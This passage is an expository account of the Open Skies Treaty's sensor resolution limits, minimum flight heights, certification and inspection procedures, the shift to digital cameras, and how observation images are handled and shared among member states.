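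The flying altitude may also differ from the calculated one because air traffic rules require many aircraft to fly at fixed cruising altitudes. The crew may choose the nearest cruising altitude, even if it is lower than the calculated one. Below 8,100 metres, the two altitudes may not differ by more than 150 metres, and the resolution must stay within 5 centimetres of 30 centimetres. A camera with a minimum height of 1,785 metres would resolve about 27.5 centimetres if flown 150 metres below that height. For cameras with minimum heights below 900 metres, the 5-centimetre limit is stricter than the 150-metre limit.

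Spitzer and Wiemker describe the resulting range of 25 to 35 centimetres as a general tolerance and connect it with the uncertainty of measuring altitude by air pressure. The Open Skies Consultative Commission's text is narrower, allowing the range as an exception when the crew has to round to a cruising altitude or flight level.

### Haze and differences between targets

Haze reduces contrast in aerial photographs by brightening dark areas, and it blurs them by scattering light between neighbouring points. Decision Three corrects for the contrast that technicians measure on the day of the test, but it doesn't adjust for the weather on the day of an observation flight.

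Armstrong argued that the formula might be insufficient because resolution also depends on visibility and on particles in the air. According to Spitzer and Wiemker, Simmons later found that the formula performed well in clear weather and matched the results of American cameras. He also examined cases in which a camera's resolution does not change in proportion to its height, although the formula assumes that it does. These findings do not contradict Armstrong, who was concerned about less clear conditions.

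Haze during the test is a problem for the observed party because it makes the camera seem less sharp than it is. If the contrast term does not fully correct this error, the minimum height will be too low, and on a clear day the camera could record detail finer than 30 centimetres. The requirement to test in clear air reduces this risk. Haze during an observation flight does not harm the observed party, since it only makes the observing party's pictures poorer.

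Differences between calibration targets caused a larger error. In August 2001, five aircraft flew over a German and a French target in a trial certification at Fürstenfeldbruck, near Munich. The two targets gave minimum heights that differed by 20 per cent, because their bars were spaced differently. For a minimum height of 1,785 metres, that is about 360 metres, or about 6 centimetres in resolution, which is more than Decision Thirteen allows for rounding. Spitzer and Wiemker recommended that the members agree on one type of target.

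The pair also say that accurately determining minimum heights is one of the treaty's weaker points, because it requires complicated procedures and a lot of training. Hungary and Romania avoided the problem in their separate 1991 Open Skies agreement by setting no resolution limit and no minimum height.

### Flying below the clouds

Clouds often lie below the height at which a good camera is allowed to operate. A camera with a minimum height of 3,000 metres cannot photograph the ground through solid cloud at 1,500 metres, even though the aircraft could easily fly under the cloud. A less sharp camera could still be used at that lower height. Early trial flights showed that it was difficult to get below low cloud without breaking the resolution limit, and in practice the lowest usable height was 800 to 1,000 metres.

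Flying that low also shortens the range of large jets. The American OC-135 can fly about 6,000 kilometres at an altitude of 6,000 metres but only half as far at 1,000 metres.

Crews can lower a camera's minimum height by using a coarser film or a filter that degrades the image. The Pod Group, ten states that shared a camera pod carried under the wing of a Hercules transport aircraft, had both options. With one type of film, its panoramic camera had to stay above 5,290 metres. Adding a degrading filter lowered the minimum to 766 metres, but at that height the camera covered a strip about four kilometres wide instead of 29. Britain used such a filter to fly its panoramic camera as low as about 850 metres.

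A degrading filter protects the observed party only if the observing party cannot remove the blur afterwards. The appendix describes a test of this on an aerial picture of an airliner, blurred evenly by computer. A program that was given the exact blur restored the original completely when the picture contained no random noise. The same method failed when the picture contained 1 per cent noise, which is almost invisible to the eye. A more advanced method recovered part of the detail, including the airliner's four engines, which the blur had hidden.

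A filter that blurs the whole picture evenly is therefore not safe enough. According to the appendix, the blur must vary across the picture, or the filter must add enough noise that the original cannot be restored. Russia asked for the German degrading filters so it could examine them in the laboratory, and extensive testing confirmed that their effect could not be reversed.

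## Limits for infrared, radar and digital cameras

Monitors can enforce the limit on film cameras by checking the aircraft's height, because a film camera records less detail the higher it flies. This does not work for radar, which can be as sharp from 10,000 metres as from 2,000. Infrared scanners and digital cameras do lose detail with height, but infrared detail also depends on how warm things are, and analysts can process digital pictures after the flight. The OSCC therefore had to work out separate rules for each kind of sensor.

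### Measuring a radar

A synthetic aperture radar sends radio pulses out to one side of the aircraft and records the echoes. It separates objects at different distances by the time their echoes take to return. The wider the range of frequencies in each pulse, the smaller the differences in distance it can detect, and a range of 50 megahertz gives a resolution of about 3 metres. Along the flight path, the radar combines echoes received at many positions, as if one long antenna had received them. When the ground is farther away, it can combine echoes over a longer stretch of the path, which makes up for the distance. Its resolution therefore depends on its design and on how the echoes are processed, so a minimum flight height would not limit it.

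In the treaty text that the Government of Canada publishes, radar resolution may be no better than 3 metres by the impulse response method, which measures how much the radar blurs a single small object. The treaty equates this resolution with the ability to separate two reflectors whose centres are at least 5 metres apart.

The two figures can describe the same radar because two blurred spots merge when they are close together. Suppose each spot is bell-shaped and 3 metres wide, and the echoes reinforce each other. The spots form a single peak when they are 3 metres apart and begin to separate only at about 3.6 metres. At 5 metres, the signal between them is about a quarter weaker than at the peaks, so an examiner can see two objects. The comparable figure for the treaty's cameras is a ground resolved distance of 60 centimetres.

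The OSCC set out the measurement in its Decision Seven of December 1992, which Tractatenblad prints in full. The examiners place nine corner reflectors on flat ground such as short grass or concrete, in three rows of three, 100 to 120 metres apart. Each reflector consists of three plates joined at right angles, like the inside corner of a box, and sends a radar pulse straight back towards the aircraft. It must return at least 10,000 times as much power as the background. For a radar with a wavelength of 3 centimetres, the decision's formula gives inside edges roughly 30 to 70 centimetres long.

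After the aircraft flies past, a computer turns the echoes into an image in which each reflector appears as a bright spot. Technicians fit a bell-shaped curve to each spot and measure the curve's width at half the peak power. They average the nine widths separately along and across the flight path. At certification they also check one spot by a more exact method. If the two results differ by more than 5 per cent, they use the more exact method for all nine spots.

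A separate line of at least 12 reflectors tests whether the radar records weak and strong echoes in proportion. The strongest reflector returns more than 300,000 times as much power as the weakest. Without this test, technicians might not notice that a strong echo had overloaded the radar and flattened the peak they measure. A flattened peak is wider, so the radar would seem coarser than it is and could show ordinary objects in more detail than the treaty allows.

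For resolution across the flight path, Decision Seven uses distance along the radar's line of sight, not along the ground. Because the radar looks down at an angle, 3 metres along the line of sight covers more than 3 metres of ground, or about 4.2 metres at 45 degrees. As with film cameras, the technical rules made the limit coarser than most readers would infer from Article IV.

When the observed party supplies the aircraft, its radar must at least be able to separate reflectors 6 metres apart.

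### Why radar was of little use

The treaty lets the radar cover a strip up to 25 kilometres wide, on one side of the aircraft at a time. The American panoramic camera photographed a slightly narrower strip from its greatest height, but the radar could also work at night and through cloud.

The radar images would have shown little beyond large structures, however. In their 2004 book on Open Skies, Dunay, Spitzer and colleagues call a resolution of 3 metres "quite crude" and expect a German radar satellite to achieve 1 metre soon. By the time the United States was debating whether to leave the treaty, commercial radar satellites offered finer images than Open Skies aircraft could legally take, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Debates Role of Satellites in Open Skies Treaty*.

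To use radar under the treaty, a state would have had to buy the equipment, fit it to an aircraft, fly it over reflectors and invite every other member to examine it. The resulting images would have been poorer than those it could buy from a satellite company. Satellites also weakened the reason for the radar limit, which was still 3 metres in 2019, because limiting aircraft protects little when other states can buy sharper images of the same place.

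### Measuring an infrared scanner

Infrared scanners record differences in heat, so their resolution depends on how much the temperature varies across the target. If two bars and the gap between them are almost the same temperature, the scanner cannot separate the bars, however wide they are. Narrow bars need a larger temperature difference than wide ones. The same scanner might therefore separate 40-centimetre bars when the difference is strong, but only 80-centimetre bars when it is weak.

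A limit of 50 centimetres therefore has no definite meaning until the members agree on the temperature difference used to test it, just as the limit for film cameras needed an agreed contrast. A larger difference makes the scanner look sharper in the test and so raises the minimum height at which the aircraft may fly, which favours the observed party. The treaty also requires each state to declare the smallest temperature difference its scanner can resolve.

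In October 1994 the OSCC adopted methods for calculating the minimum height of each infrared scanner (Decision Fifteen) and each video camera (Decision Fourteen). On the same day it adopted Decision Sixteen, on calibrating the ground equipment technicians need for both calculations. Both types of sensor can record on magnetic tape, so faulty playback equipment could distort the measurement even if the sensor worked correctly.

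Spitzer explains that the 50-centimetre limit was a compromise between the resolution of the cameras and what commercial infrared scanners could achieve from about 1,000 metres in the early 1990s. The limit was therefore close to what the equipment could do, at least at heights where an aircraft could comfortably fly.

Infrared images would have added more than radar images. According to the 2004 book, an analyst could use infrared images to monitor manoeuvres and factories by day and night, and to judge whether a vehicle was in operation from its heat. Satellites could not replace these images, because achieving the same 50-centimetre resolution from orbit would require a mirror at least 5 metres across. In 2018 Spitzer put the resolution of commercial thermal satellites at several tens of metres.

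The treaty nevertheless delayed the use of infrared. Until the end of 2005, the third year after the year the treaty entered into force, members could use an infrared scanner on a flight only if the observed party agreed. They also could not certify scanners during this period. If a scanner was difficult to remove from an aircraft, the crew had to keep it covered.

### No certified infrared or radar sensors

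In trial flights before 2002, members tested most of the sensors the treaty allows, including infrared scanners and radar. But by April 2015 no member had certified either kind for use under the treaty (Orych, 2015, *Entering the digital era of the Open Skies Treaty*). Three years later Spitzer wrote that members had so far flown only in daylight. Although Baker and Shevardnadze had agreed on all-weather sensors in 1990, in practice the treaty relied on cameras that needed daylight and gaps in the cloud.

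Germany came closest to changing this. In June 2019 its armed forces received an Airbus A319 for Open Skies flights, bought and equipped for about 120 million euros. It carries digital cameras and two thermal cameras, which together cover a strip 1,900 metres wide from a height of 1,550 metres. At that height the thermal cameras have a resolution of between 90 and 130 centimetres, so their images are only about half as sharp as the treaty allows. To reach 50 centimetres even in the sharpest part of the picture, the aircraft would have to descend to about 860 metres.

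As of September 2019, Germany could not certify its thermal cameras. The OSCC had written its certification procedure for line scanners, which build an image one line at a time, while the German cameras record a whole frame at once on a grid of heat detectors. The earlier decision on certifying line scanners was also no longer in force, so the OSCC had to agree on a new procedure, which any member could block.

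The German cameras seemed to comply with the treaty, but Germany had no agreed test to prove it. Article II defines an "infra-red line-scanning device" as one that can receive and display the heat that objects give off. Despite the name, the definition does not require the device to scan in lines, and the German cameras appear to meet it. Their resolution was also coarser than the limit.

### From film to digital cameras

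The treaty originally required still cameras to record on black and white film. In 2000 the German company Z/I Imaging presented a large digital camera for aerial mapping, and commercial operators began to replace their film cameras. As demand fell, Kodak and other manufacturers reduced or stopped production of film and developing chemicals. Members that kept their film cameras would eventually have run out of film.

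The OSCC's working group on sensors began preparing rules for digital cameras in 2006. The members classed these cameras as video cameras, a category already in the treaty, so the change needed no ratification. In May 2010 the OSCC adopted rules for cameras with up to five channels: red, green, blue, near infrared and one covering all visible light. Near infrared is light just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum, not the heat that a thermal camera records.

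The members mainly worried that someone could take pictures at 30 centimetres and then sharpen them. Orych writes that nobody can improve the resolution of a film image once it has been developed, but that there are many ways to improve the resolution of a digital image. This probably overstates the difference, since anyone can scan a negative and process it on a computer. However, digital images don't need scanning, and some digital cameras contain hardware that makes sharpening much more effective.

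One such design has two rows of light detectors, with one row shifted by half a pixel so that each records points between those of the other. A computer can combine the rows into an image almost twice as sharp as either gives alone. If a state certified such a camera with one row switched off, it could later switch the row on and obtain detail of roughly 15 centimetres from the same height. The working group found no physical way to disable this feature in the models it examined, so inspectors could not have verified that it was off.

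The group excluded these cameras and eventually all line scanners for visible light. A line scanner records the ground in thin strips as the aircraft moves, and the raw image is distorted whenever the aircraft rolls or drifts. Software has to correct the distortion, and the group considered that software too complex to control. The ban excluded some leading commercial products, although the treaty was meant to rely on commercial equipment.

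The group then had to decide whether to accept two other designs. Some cameras have several lenses, and a computer stitches the overlapping pictures together. Polish experts tested whether the overlapping areas were sharper than the rest. Almost 110 people examined pictures of calibration targets, and the experts compared more than 2,000 resulting minimum heights. They found no difference, and the members allowed these cameras.

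The other design has a mosaic of red, green and blue filters over the light detectors, so each detector records only one colour. A computer estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring detectors. There are many methods for doing this, but American experts found that the choice had no significant effect on resolution. The members also allowed these cameras.

The rules also restrict the colours a camera can record. Each colour has a nominal wavelength, which is 547 nanometres for green. The channel for each colour, meaning the range of wavelengths the camera accepts, must be at least four times as wide as the distance between its centre and the nominal wavelength. A green channel centred 10 nanometres from the nominal wavelength must be at least 40 nanometres wide. A state therefore cannot tune a narrow channel to some other wavelength, for example to pick out a particular material.

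The members also agreed on a single file format for the final images, to guard against later sharpening. After each flight, experts from both sides watch the raw data being processed into this format and then check that all the raw data has been erased, so the observing party keeps only the finished images.

According to Orych, these rules ensure that known processing techniques cannot make images sharper than 30 centimetres. This assurance is narrower than the one a minimum height gives, because members keep their images after a flight and analysts can apply any better technique invented later.

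### The dispute over Russia's digital cameras

In September 2013, Russia became the first member to present a digital camera for certification, and 58 experts from 22 states attended the event. A small Moscow company had built the system, OSDCAM 4060, from chips and lenses sold for consumer cameras. It has 40 lenses in separate groups for different heights, and metal covers block the groups not in use. The group for the lowest flights has a minimum height of about 1,100 metres and covers a strip just under 3 kilometres wide. The group for the highest flights has a minimum height of about 6,500 metres and covers a strip about 12 kilometres wide.

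Russia needed so many lenses partly because of the resolution limit. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a 12-kilometre strip is about 40,000 pixels wide, far more than a consumer camera's chip can record. Since nobody could compete on sharpness, the designers worked on coverage, and the American system that followed also combined several cameras.

The certification event raised new technical problems, which the working group had to resolve quickly. The United States then waited eight months to sign the certification document. Spitzer attributes the delay to US government agencies that suspected the new camera could gather more information than film. The officials who eventually prevailed argued that 30-centimetre resolution from a digital camera was equivalent to 30-centimetre resolution from film. Russia made its first flight with a digital camera in July 2014, over Poland.

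The argument resumed when Russia applied to fly digital cameras over the United States. Pentagon spokesman Captain Jeff Davis confirmed the application and said Russia would share all its photographs with the United States afterwards. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Russia Goes Digital* called the request a standard move under the treaty but noted that it came during tension over Ukraine.

Some people in the US Air Force worried that Russia could process the images to get finer detail than the 30-centimetre limit allowed, according to Teledyne Imaging, a camera manufacturer. A related company supplied the cameras for the Air Force's digital system, so Teledyne knew the programme but also had a commercial interest in it.

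Moscow relied on the joint examination in its reply. On 28 June 2016 the Russian Defence Ministry announced that experts from 22 members had confirmed that its digital equipment met all the treaty's requirements, according to Sputnik's *Russia First to Adopt Digital Cameras on Open Skies Flights* (2016). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, presented Russia as about to become the first member to fly digital cameras, although Russia had already done so two years earlier. The announcement concerned the Tu-154, a long-range jet. Each type of aircraft needs its own certification, so the ministry may have meant that this aircraft was now ready as well.

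The American objections combined two different concerns. The first was that processing could get around the resolution limit. The working group had spent seven years on this problem, and the ban on line scanners and the erasure of raw data directly addressed it. The second was that a digital camera can provide more information than film without exceeding the 30-centimetre limit. Film was black and white, while the Russian system records colour and near infrared. In near infrared, an analyst can distinguish living plants from cut branches laid over a vehicle. Digital images are also easier to search and compare. Spitzer acknowledges this advantage and answers that every member can have it after switching to digital cameras.

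That answer was weaker in 2016 than it would have been later, because only Russia had switched to digital cameras. The United States had pressed for them since 2005, and the American chairman of the working group had promoted them as "faster, cheaper, better". But a presidential directive did not order the Defense Department to fund them until 2012, and the department did not award a contract, worth 37 million dollars, until February 2016. In September 2019, certification was still more than a year away. Processing the digital images would also take several days, while technicians could usually develop film overnight.

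### How long a change takes

Fourteen years passed between the first large digital aerial camera and the first digital Open Skies flight.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Z/I Imaging presents a large digital aerial camera |
| 2002 | The treaty enters into force |
| 2006 | The OSCC's working group begins work on digital cameras |
| 2008 | The members check which cameras are commercially available |
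| May 2010 | The OSCC adopts rules for digital cameras |
| September 2013 | Russia presents its camera for certification |
| July 2014 | Russia makes the first digital flight |

The need for consensus explains only part of this. The working group did not start until 2006, and Russia and the United States both needed time to fund and build their cameras. The main rules came four years after the work began, and the first flight came four years after that. During the second four years, the quarrel over Cyprus paralysed the OSCC for about a year and a half, and the American delay in signing added eight months.

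The OSCC had worked much faster at first, settling the method for film cameras within about three months of the treaty's signature and the method for radar within nine. The governments had just concluded the treaty and wanted to make it work, and none yet had certified equipment that a new rule might put at a disadvantage. Later changes affected states that already owned cameras and had grown to distrust one another.

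The consensus rule kept the 30-centimetre limit in place while commercial cameras and satellites improved greatly. But it also delays harmless changes, such as a new test for a thermal camera whose resolution is coarser than the limit.

In August 2018 the United States made it even harder to add infrared or radar sensors. Spitzer describes a provision in the annual defence law that barred the government from spending money on American participation in OSCC votes to introduce them unless the president certified that Russia was complying fully with the treaty. Congress was responding to Russian restrictions on flights near Georgia and over Kaliningrad, which were unrelated to sensors. When President Donald Trump signed the law, he declared that he would treat such requirements as binding only where they were feasible and consistent with his constitutional powers.

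Only an objection blocks a decision, so an American delegate could have stayed silent without blocking one. But the law also covered other ways of approving a decision, and the other members could hardly have introduced a sensor over the known opposition of Congress. Germany, an American ally, therefore had to worry that a dispute between the United States and Russia would prevent it from using its thermal camera. The American withdrawal ended that worry, but Russia, the country Germany had most wanted to observe, left the treaty soon afterwards.

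## How aircraft are certified and images shared

A government that lets a foreign aircraft fly over its bases needs to know that the cameras on board record no more than the treaty allows. The treaty's members therefore examine every new type of aircraft together before its first observation flight. For each flight, the observed party may also inspect the aircraft when it arrives, put monitors on board and watch technicians develop the film.

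### Certification

Annex D of the treaty, which FAS reproduces, gives every member the right to take part in certifying any other member's aircraft. The host announces the certification at least 60 days ahead and sets aside seven days for it. The other members have ten days to reply. Unless they agree otherwise, no more than 40 visitors may attend, with no more than four from any one state.

At least two weeks before certification, the host sends the visitors photographs of each sensor, instructions for operating it and a description of all its parts. When the visitors arrive, the host gives them its own test results, which show how each camera's ground resolution changes with height and film. The visitors can then compare the host's claims with what they find.

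The visitors may spend up to three eight-hour periods examining the aircraft on the ground. The host must let them see all of it and must open any compartment or panel that hides part of a sensor. The visitors may take measurements, make sketches and record video, and the host has no right to review their notes. Because the host may worry that a visitor will leave a device behind, the two sides list every piece of equipment the visitors bring on board, and the host checks afterwards that they have taken all of it away.

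The aircraft then flies over calibration targets so that the examiners can work out each camera's minimum height. The host supplies the targets, so it could cheat by making the bars narrower than their stated widths. The camera would then seem less sharp than it is, and its minimum height would be set too low. The visitors may therefore check the targets on site with instruments that the host must provide. They may also watch the crew operate the sensors and technicians develop the film.

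Spitzer and Wiemker describe a full rehearsal that Germany held at Köln-Wahn airfield in June 1997. Twenty countries wanted to attend, so the 40 places were divided among them according to their flight quotas. Three groups of visitors went each day to the aircraft, the film laboratory and a calibration target about 80 kilometres away. On two days the aircraft circled over the target for about five hours to test 24 combinations of camera, film, filter and height, all of which passed. Three months later, Germany lost the aircraft in a mid-air collision and did not receive another until 2019.

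At the end of a certification, the host and the visitors analyse the results together and write a report. It gives the minimum height for each camera and confirms that the sensors and their covers meet the treaty's requirements. The aircraft counts as certified unless the participating states cannot agree on the report, in which case nobody may use it for observation flights until they settle the matter. Members that did not attend cannot reject the conclusions, so a suspicious state has good reason to take part.

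If several aircraft are of the same type and carry identical sensors, the owner needs to present only one of them. In 2002 this saved a great deal of work for the Pod Group, the ten states that shared a camera pod. According to Márton Krasznai's chapter on the treaty's entry into force in the 2004 book, treaty members agreed to certify the pod on one Hercules and accept the result for all ten states. In return, the group had to do extra tests and provide information about its other aircraft. At four events between April and July that year, treaty members certified the aircraft of 16 states.

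### The American refusal to sign in 2018

From 2 to 11 September 2018, Russia presented two new Tupolev Tu-214 jets with digital cameras for certification at Kubinka, near Moscow. It had approved the first money for them in 2006 and built the first aircraft by 2011. According to Spitzer, every visiting delegation head except the American signed the final document.

Without the American signature, Russia could not use either aircraft for observation flights. On 19 September, eight days after the event ended, the US government announced that it was ready to sign. Spitzer wrote in November that the reasons for the delay had not become public.

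The delay did Russia little harm, because the quarrel with Georgia had already stopped all quota flights that year. But it could have lasted much longer, since Annex D sets no deadline for resolving a disagreement and does not require a state to explain its refusal. The United States had held up Russia's first digital camera for eight months in 2013 and 2014.

The right to refuse helps a state protect its secrets, because no new sensor can fly over it until its own experts are satisfied. But the aircraft's owner risks spending years and large sums on a plane that a single rival can ground. When the objecting state gives no reasons, other members cannot tell whether it has found a technical fault or wants to put political pressure on the owner.

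### Inspection before a flight

Certification shows what one aircraft carried during one week. The owner could later change a lens or hide extra equipment, so the members repeat some of the checks for each flight.

The first check is of the sensor covers, which open only from outside the aircraft. If the aircraft lands in another member state on the way, that state checks the covers on landing and before departure. The observed party checks them on arrival and before the aircraft goes home.

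Once the aircraft has arrived, up to ten people from the observed party may inspect it for as long as eight hours. They compare the sensors, lenses and film with those that passed certification and look for anything that should not be on board. Annex F lets them use a video probe, X-ray and ultrasound equipment, a data analyser, infrared detectors and a 35-millimetre camera. The OSCC also approved a volt-ohm meter in its Decision Two of June 1992.

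These tools let inspectors look inside closed parts without damaging them. This partly answers the Soviet warning of 1990 that someone could hide a tiny but powerful sensor in a foreign aircraft. But ten people searching a large jet for eight hours could miss a well-hidden device, especially if they did not know what it looked like.

The ban on intercepting signals also depends on this inspection. Article IV of the treaty forbids even carrying equipment to collect them. Inspectors can object to a radio receiver before the flight, whereas monitors on board might not notice what it was recording.

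If the inspectors find a discrepancy, the observing party must show that the aircraft matches the certified one. If it cannot, the observed party may prohibit the flight. If it does, it must state the facts immediately and send all members a written explanation within seven days. A prohibited flight does not count against either side's quota, so the observing party can try again.

### The demonstration flight

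Confirming that a camera has the right lens does not establish how sharp its pictures are, so the observed party may request a demonstration flight of up to two hours over a calibration target near the airfield. The observed party supplies the target and processes the film at a nearby laboratory while the observing party watches.

If the results suggest that a camera is too sharp, the observed party may propose a different minimum height or prohibit the observation flight. If the radar is too sharp, flying higher would not help, so the observed party may ban only the radar. When a state prohibits or cancels a flight after requesting a demonstration, it must take the matter to the OSCC.

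Two further rules discourage states from requesting demonstrations just to cause delay. The observing party may have up to 24 extra hours to complete its mission. The observed party also pays for the fuel, unless the demonstration causes the observation flight to be cancelled, when the observing party pays. The OSCC set out these costs in its Decision One of December 1992, which appears in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake het open luchtruim, met bijlagen* (2002).

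With all these checks, a typical mission lasts about five days, according to Dunay and Spitzer. Any demonstration takes place on the second day and the observation flight on the third.

### Monitors on board

The observed party may put two monitors and an interpreter on the aircraft, plus one monitor for each sensor control station. On short flights by small aircraft, the observing party need only accept the two monitors and the interpreter, so some stations may not have their own monitor.

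Monitors may walk around the aircraft, enter the cockpit, listen to the radio and watch the sensors operating. They may write down the aircraft's height and how the crew uses each sensor. The chief monitor may advise the crew on following the flight plan and may speak to air traffic controllers. But monitors may not interfere with the crew, and the pilot has sole authority over the safe conduct of the flight.

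The crew may leave the planned route for safety reasons, or if the weather prevents effective use of the cameras. If the aircraft then descends below a sensor's minimum height, the observed party may forbid the use of that sensor. If the aircraft goes more than 50 kilometres off its route, the observed party may forbid the use of all sensors beyond that distance. These rules and the ban on circling keep the crew from using bad weather as an excuse to examine a different site or take a closer look.

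Monitors can only give instructions, however, and cannot switch off a camera themselves. If the crew ignored an instruction, the monitors would have their notes as evidence, and the film would still be on board when the aircraft landed.

### When a member suspects a sensor

If a member that has seen the aircraft in use thinks a sensor does not match the certified one, it notifies all the other members. The aircraft's owner must then make sure that the sensor matches, by repairing, adjusting or replacing it if necessary. If the member that raised the concern asks, the owner must also prove the match on a demonstration flight the next time it uses the aircraft. Other members that have expressed concern may send their own people.

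If doubts remain, the members may refer the dispute to the OSCC. This final step is weak because the OSCC decides by consensus, so the owner can block any finding against itself. The observed party has more power at the airfield, where it can request its own demonstration and prohibit a flight that breaks the treaty. Countries not about to receive the aircraft have only the slower procedure.

### Why a secretive state may supply the aircraft

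Under the taxi option, the observed party avoids most of these problems by supplying the aircraft. It does not have to search for hidden equipment because its own technicians installed everything on board. Its pilots also fly the aircraft.

The observing party then worries instead that the sensors may be too weak. The treaty therefore requires the observed party to provide every category of sensor, in the maximum number and at the maximum capability permitted, unless the two sides agree otherwise. The aircraft must also be able to fly at least half the planned distance without refuelling.

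The rules for the two arrangements are similar, with the roles largely reversed.

| | Observing party brings the aircraft | Observed party supplies the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | The observed party, with up to ten people | The observing party, with up to five people |
| What they examine | The whole aircraft and its sensors | The sensors and their associated equipment |
| What they look for | Sensors that are too sharp, and hidden equipment | Sensors that do not match the certified ones |
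| The inspecting side's role on board | Its monitors watch the crew and sensors | Its representatives direct the sensors and may operate them |
| If a camera disappoints in a demonstration | The observed party may propose another minimum height or prohibit the flight | The observing party may propose another minimum height, accept other sensors, wait for repairs or cancel |

Under the taxi option, the observing party still chooses the route and directs the sensors, so the observed party does not decide what the cameras record. If the observing party's representatives operate the sensors themselves, the observed party is not responsible for any poor images that result.

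Members were supposed to be able to supply the full set of sensors from January 2006. By 2015 none had certified an infrared scanner or a radar, so an observed party that supplied an aircraft with only cameras needed the observing party's agreement. The observing party could hardly insist on the missing sensors, because it had not certified them either.

Supplying the aircraft is also a burden. Under Decision One, the observing party pays for fuel, oil and similar supplies, while the observed party pays the other running costs. Russia, which had insisted on the taxi option, soon began to give it up in some cases. In July 2002 it announced that it would not normally supply aircraft for flights from Ulan-Ude, near Lake Baikal. Around the same time, it let France, Britain and the United States each use another aircraft for a flight from near Moscow.

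Krasznai attributes the Ulan-Ude decision to financial, logistical and technical reasons, since Russia's only certified aircraft at the time were medium-range An-30s. He also thinks Russia's position had become more flexible. If the Russian military had still considered hidden sensors a serious danger, it would probably not have accepted foreign aircraft over Siberia to save money. The option may still have been important in 1992, because Russia could waive it for one flight and use it for the next, and the trial flights had since given Russia experience with foreign aircraft and crews.

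### From the aircraft to the laboratory

The crew may look at images on a screen during the flight to check that the sensors are working, but may not transmit them. According to Dunay and Spitzer, this ban was meant to stop anyone from using a flight to direct an almost immediate attack. At least a day normally passes between taking the pictures and handing over the developed film.

When the crew removes a roll of film from a camera, it seals the roll in a container with both sides present. Either side may have the film developed. If the observed party does, it must finish within three days of the aircraft's arrival at the airport from which the team will leave. If the observing party takes the film home, it must finish within ten days after the party departs. The other side may send two officials to watch technicians open the container, develop the film and make copies.

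Technicians also add a strip with 21 known shades of grey to each roll of film. After developing the film, both sides compare the strip with the standard for that type of film. A laboratory that spoiled the pictures, by accident or on purpose, would usually alter the strip too. During the trial period, Spitzer and Wiemker expected that some members' laboratories might not meet the strict technical requirements, but thought the teams would overcome this by cooperating.

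The observing party keeps the original negative, and the observed party may have a complete copy made directly from it at the observing party's expense. If the aircraft carries two identical cameras, there are two originals, and the side that did not supply the aircraft chooses first. The supplier therefore gains nothing by putting worse film in one camera, because it may end up with that film.

Each roll carries the flight's reference number, and each frame has its own number, so a missing frame would leave a gap in the numbering. The crew also records the aircraft's position and height at the start of each observation period and after any significant change, so anyone with a copy can check whether the aircraft was above the camera's minimum height.

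If a flight ends early because of a fault on the observed party's side, such as a broken sensor on an aircraft it supplied, the observing party decides whether to count the flight against the quotas. It may keep the images only if it counts the flight.

### Copies for the other members

Every member receives a report on each flight within seven days of the team's departure. The report gives the route, the weather and when each sensor was working, so other members can judge whether the images might interest them. Any member may then request copies of some or all of the images from the observing party.

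Decision One requires the observing party to supply the copy at a "fair and reasonable price", which the two states agree between themselves. The OSCC was to review the arrangement after a year of experience. The state requesting the copy must also inform the observed party, which therefore learns who is interested in its territory.

This gives small states access to far more images than they could collect themselves. Portugal's quota allows it at most two flights a year, but it could in principle have requested images from all of the roughly 100 missions that members flew in 2017. It would have needed analysts to use them, but no aircraft, crew or satellite. Dunay and Spitzer point out that digital and radar images require more technology and expertise than film.

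A small state also cannot choose where other members fly. Several neighbours of Russia have no reconnaissance satellites, and copies of other members' images help them only if those images cover the places that concern them. States can partly solve this problem by sharing flights, as Ukraine did in 2017 when it joined flights over Russia led by the United States, Canada and Sweden.

The observed party benefits from knowing exactly what the other side has photographed. When a satellite passes overhead, a government may know the orbit but has to guess what the camera recorded. After an Open Skies flight, it can examine the same pictures as the observing party, see whether a sensitive object was visible and decide whether to worry. It can also use the pictures to improve its camouflage, as NATO feared in 1990. This was acceptable in a treaty meant to build confidence, since the observed party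 already had a day's notice to cover whatever it could move.

Joint handling also makes the pictures hard to forge. Spitzer writes that satellite images cannot match the authenticity of Open Skies pictures. If the observing party altered a picture to make an accusation, the observed party could produce its own copy. The observed party could hardly claim that a genuine picture was false after its officials had watched technicians develop it. A state that relies on a satellite picture has to ask others to trust its account of where the picture came from and whether anyone has changed it.

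However, this advantage mainly helps governments convince one another. The images are not classified, but only state agencies may have them, so journalists and independent researchers cannot check them. In 2004, Dunay and Spitzer already considered this restriction somewhat outdated, because anyone could buy satellite images with pixels of 1 metre or less.

### What happens to the images later

Under Article IX, members may use the images only for the purposes of the treaty. Those purposes are broad, ranging from openness about military activities to crisis management, so a government could justify many uses. The treaty also does not let one member inspect another's archives or question its analysts, so once the film has left the laboratory, the observed party has to rely on the other side's promise to comply.

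Sharing makes this problem worse. When the treaty had 34 members, up to 33 other governments could obtain the same images, and each could compare them with its own satellite images and intelligence reports. Spitzer says that France, Germany, Italy and Britain used Open Skies images to supplement their satellite reconnaissance of Russia and Belarus. An image that reassures one government about a neighbour's forces could also help another select military targets, and the United States later accused Russia of using Open Skies images this way.

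The observed party can therefore control the images only until the other members have their copies. After that, it is protected by the resolution limit, which kept the cameras from recording finer detail.

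## Whether the limits held and why the United States and Russia left

By early October 2019 the treaty's members had made about 1,500 observation flights, according to a November 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service. They had also made more than 400 trial flights before the treaty entered into force. The Russian Foreign Ministry says Russia alone received more than 500 observation missions.

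The State Department calculated that the United States had flown over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia had flown over it. The Russian ministry puts the ratio at about two to one. The State Department's 2019 figures, which the Heritage Foundation (2020) quotes, are closer to the Russian estimate, with 18 American flights and eight Russian ones.

Governments used the flights mostly to look at large, fixed things. A former senior American official told Reif and Bugos (*Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints*, 2020) that the United States and its allies had photographed Russian railway lines, which are hard to capture in one satellite pass. The pictures helped them judge how Russia could move troops and nuclear warheads. The Americans also photographed the nuclear test site at Novaya Zemlya and previewed sites their inspectors would visit under nuclear arms treaties.

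Spitzer adds chemical weapons depots to the list. He also notes that after Russia stopped carrying out the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007, Open Skies flights were still a way to look at bases covered by that treaty. None of these uses required detail finer than 30 centimetres.

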